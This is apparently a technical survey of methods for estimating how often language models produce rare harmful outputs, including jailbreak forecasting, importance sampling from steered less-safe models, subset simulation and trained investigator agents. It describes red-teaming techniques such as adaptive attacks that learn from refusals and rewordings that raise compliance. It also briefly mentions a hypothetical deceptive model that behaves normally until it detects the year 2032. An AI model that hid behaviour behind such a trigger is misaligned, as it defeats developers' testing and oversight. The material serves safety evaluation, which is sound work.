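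*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues used the same judges for their forecasts and for the results that tested them. Their small forecast errors therefore show that they can predict how many requests a judge will flag, which may be more than the number that truly succeed.

All these forecasts treat each attempt as a new draw with a fixed success probability. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who use earlier replies to choose their next attempt. Such attackers may succeed much sooner than forecast, because they can learn from a refusal how to make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

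## Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Forecasts of rare failures depend on elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones directly takes many replies. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester draws replies from a source that produces the behaviour often, usually a less safe version of the same model, and weights each reply to estimate the original model's probability of producing it. Testers can apply the same idea to the choice of query, but the methods described here keep the query fixed and vary only the reply.

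### Deriving the estimate

Let P(o) be the probability that the original model writes reply o to the query, and Q(o) the probability that the modified model does. As before, B(o) is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and 0 if not. The elicitation probability p is the total probability of all bad replies:

p = Σ P(o) × B(o).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(o) × [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o).

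The right-hand side is the average of [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o) over replies from the modified model. The tester can therefore draw N replies from that model, give each the weight w = P(o)/Q(o), add up the weights of the bad ones and divide by N:

estimate = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w_N B_N) / N.

Each term has an average of exactly p, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires only that the modified model can write every bad reply that the original can. If Q(o) were zero for one of them, that reply would never be sampled and the estimate would leave out its share of the risk.

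Models write one token at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To find the weight, the tester runs the finished reply through both models, takes the ratio of their probabilities for each token, and multiplies these ratios together.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a modified model gives the bad reply in 100 of 500 samples, and these 100 replies have an average weight of 0.0005. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for the original model. If the tester had drawn the 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no bad replies.

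If all 100 weights were equal, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies to match that, or 2,500 times as many. The actual reduction in replies is much smaller because the weights differ.

### When a few weights dominate

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. In slightly simplified notation, the variance of the estimate, relative to p², is

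[(1 − r)/r + c²/r] / N,

where r is the share of the modified model's replies that are bad, and c is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the average weight. The first part shrinks as the modified model misbehaves more often. The second grows as the weights become more uneven. In the example r is 0.2, so with equal weights the standard error is 9%. If the weights had a standard deviation three times their average, it would be 31%, and direct sampling could match it with about 100,000 replies instead of 1.25 million.

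A single reply can account for most of the estimate. Suppose 99 of the 100 bad replies have a weight of 0.0001 and the last has a weight of 0.0401. The average weight is still 0.0005 and the estimate is still 0.0001, but without that one reply the estimate would be 0.00002. The effective sample size falls as the weights become more uneven, so a low value is a sign of this problem. For these 100 replies it is about 1.6.

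A high effective sample size is less informative, because the formula uses only the replies that the tester drew. The table gives an invented case with two kinds of bad reply. The modified model complies bluntly, while the original rarely complies and usually hedges first when it does.

| Kind of bad reply | Probability, original | Probability, modified | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
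| Hedged | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the tester sees only blunt replies. The weights are then all equal, the effective sample size is the full 500, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true 0.0001. In the other 0.5% of tests, one hedged reply with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.016, which is 160 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, as the derivation shows, but almost every individual estimate is wrong.

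Yang and colleagues warn that a modified model can produce the behaviour through text that is very unnatural for the original, and only rarely in the ways the original would. Making the model as unsafe as possible is therefore a poor strategy.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's errors either. In the 500-sample example, the 400 harmless replies have an average weight of about 1.25, because the original model writes them more often than the modified one. Wrongly flagging one of them would add about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. Testers can catch such errors by reading the flagged replies with the largest weights.

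### Choosing the modified model

An ideal source would produce only bad replies, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give p exactly. Nobody can build this source without already knowing p, so Angell and colleagues search for the closest match within a family of altered models. They create these models by steering the original model's activations to make it less safe, varying three settings.

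One setting is the strength of the steering. Stronger steering produces more bad replies but moves the model further from the original, so the weights become more uneven.

Another setting mixes the two models by averaging their next-token probabilities at each step, with a share α for the original model and the rest for the steered one. Every token keeps at least α times its original probability, so the ratio of its original probability to its mixed probability can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5, the weight is at most 2 for one token, 1,024 for ten and about 10^30 for 100, and this last limit is too high to offer practical protection.

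The last setting is when to switch from the steered model to the original. After the switch, both probabilities in the ratio are the same, so later tokens don't affect the weight. Switching after ten tokens would keep the limit at 1,024 however long the reply is. Switching works best when the opening of a reply largely determines whether the rest is harmful.

Angell and colleagues choose among the combinations using the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. They draw replies from a random assortment of the altered models, keep the harmful ones and weight them to match their proportions under the original model. They then choose the combination that gives these replies the highest weighted average log-probability. They can score a combination without drawing new samples, because they only need to compute the probabilities of replies they already have.

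They chose the combination using 10% of the requests in the benchmark, then used the same altered model for every request. This saves work, but a combination that suits most requests may miss how the original model usually fails on a particular one.

### Accuracy on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 replies to each request from the altered model, and the resulting estimates generally agreed with rates from 10,000 direct samples. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. These figures leave out the samples used to choose the altered model, which are shared across all the requests.

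The optimised model also had a lower squared error than any of the models steered at various fixed strengths. 500 weighted samples yielded a non-zero probability estimate for considerably more requests than 1,000 direct samples did.

The evidence is much weaker for the rarest failures. The comparison excludes requests with no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, which were 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. For those requests there was nothing to check the estimates against. Even a reference rate of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful reply, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000.

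The method sometimes gives far smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues report for one request to Phi-4. No feasible number of direct samples could confirm that estimate. It might be right, or the altered model might have missed the most common way for Phi-4 to fail.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

Besides compliance with forbidden requests, Angell and colleagues used the method to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy) or invent facts (hallucination). For each trait they used 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an animal that doesn't exist.

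A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted only if both scores were at least 50. The coherence rule matters because steering can make a model write nonsense, which is weak evidence of how the original model would fail.

At every sample size, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. When a behaviour is common, direct sampling is already accurate enough that importance sampling adds little.

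### Rewording a request

Because the estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure 25 plain rewordings of each request. For one request, the highest estimate among the rewordings was 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording, and 19% for Phi-4, up from about 1 in a million.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. But the riskiest rewordings were also much riskier in fresh replies from the unmodified models, for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results used no importance weights, so they don't depend on importance sampling having worked.

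A precise estimate for one wording can therefore misrepresent the risk of a request. As an invented example, suppose users are equally likely to choose any of 25 wordings, of which 24 have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one has a probability of 10%. The average is 0.4%, about 4,000 times the figure for a typical wording. A tester who measured only one wording, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of missing nearly all the risk.

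### Extending a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they extrapolate instead of weighting its replies. In their method, logit path extrapolation, they blend the less safe model with the original in varying proportions, measure how often the behaviour occurs in blends where it is common, and extend the trend to estimate its rate in the original.

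The blending uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before software converts them into probabilities. A number α sets the original model's share of the blend, from 0 (only the less safe model) to 1 (only the original). Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate falls along a nearly straight line as α rises, unless the rate is close to 100%. They fit the line only to blends with a rate below 50%.

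A simple case shows why a straight line is plausible. If the first token alone decided whether the model complied or refused, blending the logits would change the log odds along an exactly straight line. When the probability is small, it almost equals the odds, so its logarithm would follow nearly the same line. Real replies involve many tokens, so the straight line is an empirical finding, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may not hold elsewhere.

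The following figures are invented.

| Original's share, α | Rate of bad replies |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (measured) | 25% |
| 0.7 (measured) | 5% |
| 0.8 (measured) | 1% |
| 0.9 (extended) | 0.2% |
| 1.0 (extended) | 0.04% |

Each step divides the rate by five, so the estimate for the original model is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. With 100 replies per blend, the 1% comes from a single bad reply. If there had been two by chance, the fitted line would have given 0.14%, more than three times as much.

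The stopping rule may also bias the estimates upwards. The procedure tests blends progressively closer to the original model, stops at the first one that gives no bad replies, and leaves that blend out. In the example, a test of 100 replies at α = 0.9 would include at least one bad reply only 18% of the time. When it did, the measured rate would be at least 1%, five times the true rate.

### The test on Qwen 3 4B

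Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it with its refusals removed. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept those the model never complied with in 100 attempts. They split these requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, and measured how well an estimate from fewer samples could tell the two groups apart.

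They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group receives a higher estimate than one from the safer group. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With 100 replies per blend, the method needed 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to reach the same AUROC. Using only 10 replies per blend to find where the line should start increased the reduction to 28 times, and the best setting reached about 30 times.

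AUROC measures only the ranking. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the AUROC would be the same. The result therefore supports using the method to choose which requests to test further, but it is weak evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The groups are also uncertain. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being put in the safer group, and one false alarm by the judge in 100,000 replies would put a safe request in the riskier group.

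The method also beat importance sampling in this test. But the version of importance sampling tested weighted replies taken straight from the model without refusals, and it omitted the mixing, switching and optimisation that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even. A comparison with their full method, on more than one small model, would be more informative.

### Copying promising partial replies

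Other methods build up to a rare reply in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that physicists and chemists use to simulate rare molecular events. All the text comes from the original model, so the tester doesn't need a less safe version.

The tester starts many replies at once and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, software groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to turn bad, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It then redistributes the weights within each group so that the group's total stays the same.

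In an invented example, 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look risky. The software replaces them with 50 harmless-looking replies weighted 0.0196 each and 50 copies of the risky ones weighted 0.0004 each. If five of the risky copies end badly and no other reply does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

This estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, but poor groups make it imprecise. The 50 risky copies also come from only two parents, so they carry less information than 50 independent replies. Liu and colleagues group early drafts by the model's activations, because a few words rarely show how a reply will turn out, and later drafts by the judge's score.

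In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued the opening of a story, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. A million direct samples gave an estimated toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates from two of the best versions of the method averaged 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000. The close agreement is partly luck, because the standard deviation between runs was about 2 in 100,000, more than the rate itself, and the direct-sampling estimate is based on only 13 toxic stories. By the paper's calculation, these versions were about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

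Liu and colleagues also compared methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. In three categories, their method's estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while their implementation of Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Liu and colleagues describe that method differently from Angell and colleagues, so the comparison may not reflect the original. The failures also weren't very rare. The rate in the first category was 2.6%, so 1,024 direct samples would have been about as precise as the new method. The new method's advantage over direct sampling was clearer in the third category, where the rate was 0.25%.

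A more distinctive strength of the method is that its samples remain useful if the definition of the behaviour changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event nearly seven times as common. Reused samples from the two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on the original definition. Estimates from the new method's versions were off by 1% to 14%.

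One of those rival methods was twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains an extra function to score partial replies, uses the scores to guide the model towards the rare behaviour, and then corrects for the guidance with weights. *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models* (2026), which shares four authors with the weighted ensemble paper, presents a method from the same family. These methods need training, and when the judge gives only a yes or no, the training needs examples of the rare behaviour.

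### Editing complete replies

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from complete replies and revise them. At each step, the software cuts off the end of a reply, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule favours replies with a high score for the property of interest.

The researchers run this process at several strengths of bias. The replies resemble ordinary ones when the bias is weak, and most are extreme when it is strong. Neighbouring strengths produce overlapping sets of replies, and the researchers use these overlaps to work out how much each set should count towards the original model's distribution.

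Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the approach on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Among other things, they ask how often it writes text that scores as very hard to read on a standard readability formula. The formula gives every reply a score, so the software can check whether an edit has moved closer to such text. It could not check this with a judge that only answers yes or no.

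Gradual editing can also miss bad replies that are unlike the ones already found. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events in which a particular token appears. It was accurate for moderately rare events but produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times as much compute as their own method.

### Much rarer events

Yang and colleagues train a separate version of the model for each event. Their method, iterative unalignment, gradually changes the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly with events such as a particular token appearing in a reply of up to 50 tokens.

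The researchers chose these events because their true probabilities can be calculated. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token even if it writes something else. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many replies, gives the chance that the token appears at all. The researchers could therefore check their estimates for events as rare as one in a billion.

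Sampling from the trained model took about 1,100 samples to estimate an event's probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. These figures are for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token replies from GPT-2. Even counting training, the method used hundreds of times less computation than direct sampling.

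For more common events, training takes more computation than it saves. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, in which three tokens had to appear in order, the method used about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. In that series, the two methods needed equal computation at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000.

The training also needs a signal that improves as the model gets closer to producing the event. For a single token, the model's probability of writing it is an obvious choice. No equally simple signal exists for a reply that encourages a delusion, so these results don't show that the method could measure such behaviour at a rate of one in a billion.

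### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need more access than a company gives its customers.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering | Model weights and token probabilities |
| Logit path extrapolation | Next-token scores from the model and a less safe version |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and the means to train them |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations | The model's internal activations |
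| Weighted ensemble, grouped by score | The ability to continue partial replies, and a judge that can score them |
| Editing complete replies | The ability to continue partial replies, and a numerical score |

Developers have this access to their own models. Pernice and Aranguri note that developers usually also have versions with less safety training, which could serve as the less safe model. Outside researchers can apply all six methods to open models. For closed models, they may be able to use only the last two, and only if the company lets them continue a reply from a chosen point.

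Sustained questioning can shrink the effective sample size further. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, but they describe an extension in which a simulated user responds to each reply. The user's probabilities are the same under both models and cancel out, so a conversation's weight is the product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each reply. If, for illustration, uneven weights halved the effective sample size at every turn, ten turns would divide it by 1,024.

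Logit path extrapolation avoids this problem because it has no weights. Pernice and Aranguri suggest running a whole questioning program against each blend, recording whether it ever succeeds, and extending the trend to the original model. They haven't tested this, and the trend may not stay linear when a small change in one reply can alter every later turn.

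## Searching for triggering inputs while keeping track of their probability

Methods that draw replies from a less safe version of the model keep the prompt fixed and look for rare replies. A behaviour can also be rare because hardly any prompt triggers it, and testers then have to find such a prompt first. Search programs can do this well, typically by testing a prompt, changing a few words, keeping the change if the reply moves closer to the behaviour, and repeating. Finding a triggering prompt proves that one exists, but it doesn't show how often users would send one.

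### How a search loses the frequency

In a hypothetical example, a search program tries 20,000 prompts and 500 of them trigger the behaviour. Because the program built new prompts from earlier successes, the 2.5% success rate measures how well it finds triggering prompts rather than how often the behaviour occurs in use. If those 500 prompts together make up one in 100 million user queries, they add at most that fraction to the rate in use. Triggering prompts that the program never found could add far more.

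Testers can estimate how often the behaviour occurs if the search program draws each prompt with a known probability. They weight each prompt by its probability in the query distribution divided by its probability in the search, as in importance sampling from a less safe model. A prompt that makes up one in 10 million queries but one in 100 search attempts gets a weight of 0.00001. An ordinary search doesn't provide these probabilities because it adjusts after every result. Testers can also approach the failure in stages and measure the probability of each stage, or extrapolate from the model's internal activity without finding a failing prompt.

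These calculations need an exactly defined query distribution. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a real user's message, so the experiments mostly use artificial prompts.

### Rare tokens in small models

Earlier research estimated the probability of rare failures in image models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the same problem in language models. Wu and Hilton were concerned that an input too rare to appear in testing can become common after release, especially if attackers look for it.

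The researchers simplified the problem so that they could check the answers. The "behaviour" is that the model picks one particular next token, so the experiment needs no judge. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so only the input is random. The eight kinds of random input include hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The tokens in an input are drawn independently, so the probability of the whole input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

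Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times to estimate these probabilities. With that many random inputs, a token with a probability of one in a million would have only a 6% chance of appearing at least once. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, because 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

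Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score, but still draws every token independently, so it may fail when the score is high only if the last two tokens match. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending more time where the score is high, so it can find such combinations.

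The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need an input that produces the target. The simpler one measures the gap between the target's score and the highest score for each random input, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the gap would close. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's activations for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 inputs, this would give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

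The combinations are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. Suppose the target appears exactly when both parts are unusually high, and each part is that high for one input in 10,000. The method would estimate the target's probability at about 1 in 100 million. The true probability would be zero if the parts were never high together, and 1 in 10,000 if they always were.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling usually gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both beat random sampling. They got similar results on four kinds of input that they had set aside until the methods were final.

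They nevertheless remained interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if the search succeeds. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search that never found the right clue would give an estimate of zero. He therefore expects more from methods that examine a model's internals.

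With a good estimate, developers could also train the model to lower the estimated probability of a behaviour. With importance sampling, this is much the same as adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them. Activation extrapolation might let them reduce the risk from inputs that no search has found.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

The ranking of methods depends on how researchers score errors. Wu and Hilton used a rule called the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate g is

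p/g − ln(p/g) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The rule penalizes underestimates more heavily, which suits safety work. But it divides by the estimate, so it can't score an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by fitting a curve to each method's estimates and scoring the adjusted values.

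In July 2026, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu re-examined this comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. This matters most for importance sampling, which often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. The original comparison used the curve to convert those zeros into usable estimates, which a tester couldn't do without the true probabilities.

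Their own rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite loss, and has a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With one illustrative choice of settings, the loss is about 6 for an estimate ten times too low and about 95 for an estimate of zero. The rule still uses the true probabilities to score the estimates, but doesn't use them to adjust the estimates before scoring.

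### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimation method, which belongs to a family that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ be increasingly extreme events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. The probability of the last is

Pr(Aₘ) = Pr(A₁) × Pr(A₂ | A₁) × … × Pr(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁),

where Pr(A₂ | A₁) is the probability of A₂ given that A₁ has happened. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can become three steps of 1 in 10 each, and a tester needs far fewer samples to measure a step of 1 in 10.

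Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published one version, subset simulation, in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering. Applied to prompts, it works as follows.

1. The tester draws 1,000 prompts from the query distribution and gives each reply a severity score.
2. The tester sets a threshold that the top 100 replies reach. A random prompt therefore has a chance of about 0.1 of reaching it.
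3. Software makes small random changes to those 100 prompts until it has a new set of 1,000. It rejects any change that takes the reply back below the threshold.
4. The tester sets a higher threshold at the top 10% of the new set and repeats the process. Once a set contains enough replies that show the target behaviour, their share of the set is the last factor in the chain.

Subset simulation accepts or rejects changes to a prompt by rules that preserve the relative probabilities of all the prompts whose replies are above the severity threshold. Improbable prompts therefore stay improbable, and the method can still estimate how often the behaviour occurs. An ordinary search would always prefer the prompt with the more severe reply, however improbable that prompt was.

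The method needs a severity score that rises as prompts get closer to triggering the failure. If the trigger is an exact phrase, a prompt with half the phrase may get an ordinary reply, so the intermediate thresholds won't guide the search towards the full phrase. The estimate can then miss a whole kind of failure.

Parulekar and Liu use the same chain, but on the model's activations instead of its prompts. They fit a distribution to activations from random inputs, then simulate activations that come progressively closer to producing the target token. This avoids searching for a triggering input, but the estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one, especially at the extremes.

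When the scoring penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The same reversal appeared under older scoring rules. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while one with limited time to investigate alarms might not. The tests covered the same single tokens and small transformers setting, so they don't show which method would work best on a large chatbot.

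### A chain of four levels for Claude Sonnet 4.6

Eshra and colleagues apply subset simulation to full replies from much larger models. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the prompt and the reply, so they could also test closed models. They measured two behaviours that waste computation, overlong replies (at least 20,000 tokens in most tests) and extreme repetition, but did not measure harmful speech.

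A second model, the surrogate, helps define the prompt distribution. Software draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into 40 points in the same space as the surrogate's token embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its tokens. It builds the prompt from the token nearest each point, and the result needn't make sense. Small changes to the 200 numbers may alter only some of the tokens, so the software can move gradually from one prompt to another.

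The table shows the chain for overlong replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort.

| Level | Starting group | Next threshold | Share reaching it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All prompts | 878 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | At least 878 tokens | 1,719 tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | At least 1,719 tokens | 8,118 tokens | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | At least 8,118 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 0.335 | 0.000335 |

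The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. The first level took 1,000 evaluations. Each later level took 900, because 100 prompts carried over from the level before, which brought the total to 3,700.

If the researchers had drawn 3,700 prompts directly, they would have found about 1.2 overlong replies on average, with a 29% chance of finding none. If all the samples were independent, the chain's standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match that. The real error is probably larger, because 900 of the prompts at each later level are altered versions of the same 100.

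GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, had an estimated 1.3% probability of giving an overlong reply, about 39 times Claude's. In nearly all of these replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget, so the user would have seen no text. Part of the gap may come from a safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts to Claude. If none of the blocked prompts counted as overlong, Claude's rate on the rest would be about 0.12%, and GPT-5.4's would be about 11 times as high. Unlike the open models, both models also sampled their replies at random, so these estimates reflect both rare prompts and rare replies.

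### Checks and changes of prompt distribution

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four tests on open models, two for each behaviour. They ran RareTrap five times in each test, and in all four tests the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these tests covered, and they didn't run the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that ties, such as many replies of the same length, can bias the estimated probability at a level.

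Many of the measured behaviours weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behaviour, at least 20 of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour, so the researchers reported the direct estimate and never used the chain.

Changing the surrogate changes the prompt distribution, and the estimates can change with it.

| Model and behaviour | Surrogate: estimate | Other surrogate: estimate | Ratio |
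|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2, overlong | Itself: 54.5% | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.93% | 59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | Qwen3-0.6B: 5.0% | Qwen2.5-0.5B: 0.088% | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, overlong | Itself: 30.5% | Qwen3-0.6B: 1.8% | 17 |
| Qwen3-14B, overlong | Qwen3-0.6B: 0.39% | Itself: 0.33% | 1.2 |

Eshra and colleagues describe the changes as up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest in their published results is a factor of 59. The way software turns random numbers into tokens can also affect the output, even with the same surrogate. With Nemotron Nano as its own surrogate, the median reply reached the 20,003-token limit under RareTrap's procedure but was only 592 tokens long under a simpler one.

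Each value applies to a different set of prompts, so none is a rate in deployment, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. Two models were tested with the same pair of surrogates, and under both surrogates Qwen3.8-27B had the higher rate of overlong replies and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the higher rate of repetition. This consistency is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that rankings are generally stable.

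### Training a model to write the prompts

Because random changes to a prompt rarely produce something a person might write, researchers can instead train an automated investigator to write prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues aim to make the investigator match the posterior distribution of prompts, which is the probability of each prompt given that the target reply appeared. The training also favours fluent text over gibberish.

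A perfect match would give the frequency as well. By Bayes' rule, for a prompt x and a target reply y,

Pr(y) = Pr(x) × Pr(y | x) / Pr(x | y).

Suppose a prompt has a probability of one in a million, produces the target reply half the time, and accounts for 5% of the cases in which that reply appears. The reply's overall probability is then 0.000001 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. The same calculation for any other prompt that can produce the reply would give the same answer.

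In practice, investigators don't match the posterior perfectly, and Pr(x) here is the prompt's probability under a language model, not among real users. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues report success rates under probing, like those from Anthropic's Bloom tool, rather than frequencies. Their investigators succeeded on 100% of the harmful behaviours in AdvBench, a public benchmark, and brought out hallucinations 85% of the time.

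### Deriving the propensity bound

An investigator learns by trial and error, so it needs some sign of progress. If one prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion and another has 1 in 10 million, 100 replies to each will almost certainly contain no failures. Both prompts then receive the same reward, even though the second is 100 times more likely to elicit a failure.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the propensity bound in 2025 to solve this problem. The method samples replies from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily than the original model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a reward that combines a judge's score for the reply with a correction for how likely the original model is to write that reply, compared with the proposal model. The reward can therefore rise long before the original model shows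 the behaviour in testing.

The bound is easiest to derive when the judge answers only yes or no and the proposal model, Q, writes only bad replies. As in importance sampling, the average of the weights P(o)/Q(o) over replies drawn from Q is the total probability, under the original model P, of the bad replies that Q can write. The elicitation probability p is at least that large, and it is larger if P can also write bad replies that Q cannot.

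The average of some logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log p ≥ average of [log P(o) − log Q(o)].

Suppose three replies have weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Their ordinary average is 0.0037. The average of their logarithms corresponds to 0.001, which is the bound. If all the weights were equal, the bound would equal the ordinary average. With only three replies, the calculated bound could be too high by chance, so a tester needs more samples and a margin for error before reporting it.

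An importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong when the modified model misses a common way of failing. The propensity bound then gets lower but remains true. If the behaviour is graded on a scale instead of marked yes or no, the bound covers both how often the model shows the behaviour and how strongly.

A bound averaged over the investigator's prompts applies only to those prompts. To bound the rate in another query distribution, the tester would also have to correct for how likely each prompt is in that distribution. Suppose the bound is 1% and every prompt is a million times less likely to come from a user than from the investigator (invented figures). The bound on the rate among users' queries would then be 1 in 100 million. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce's search methods don't show how likely the situations they find are in the real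 world. She suggests measuring behaviours directly in user data where possible, or building realistic simulated users to compare models.

### Behaviours that investigators found

Transluce trained investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. Such failures are more worrying for everyday use than ones that need a strange string of characters, although hardly anyone may send these prompts either.

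*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue, covers more behaviours in newer models. It describes more than 1,300 patterns in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One of its two search methods gradually changed prompts using access to the model's internals, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. The patterns range from inventing a name for the user, or claiming to have a body, to encouraging suicide. In another example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma.

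After grouping similar prompts, Chowdhury and colleagues drew many new replies to estimate how often each pattern appeared. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. Resampling matters because a search keeps prompts that happened to succeed. If a hypothetical search tested 1,000 prompts once each, and each prompt had a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, it would keep about ten, each with an apparent success rate of 100%. New replies to those ten would show the behaviour about 1% of the time on average.

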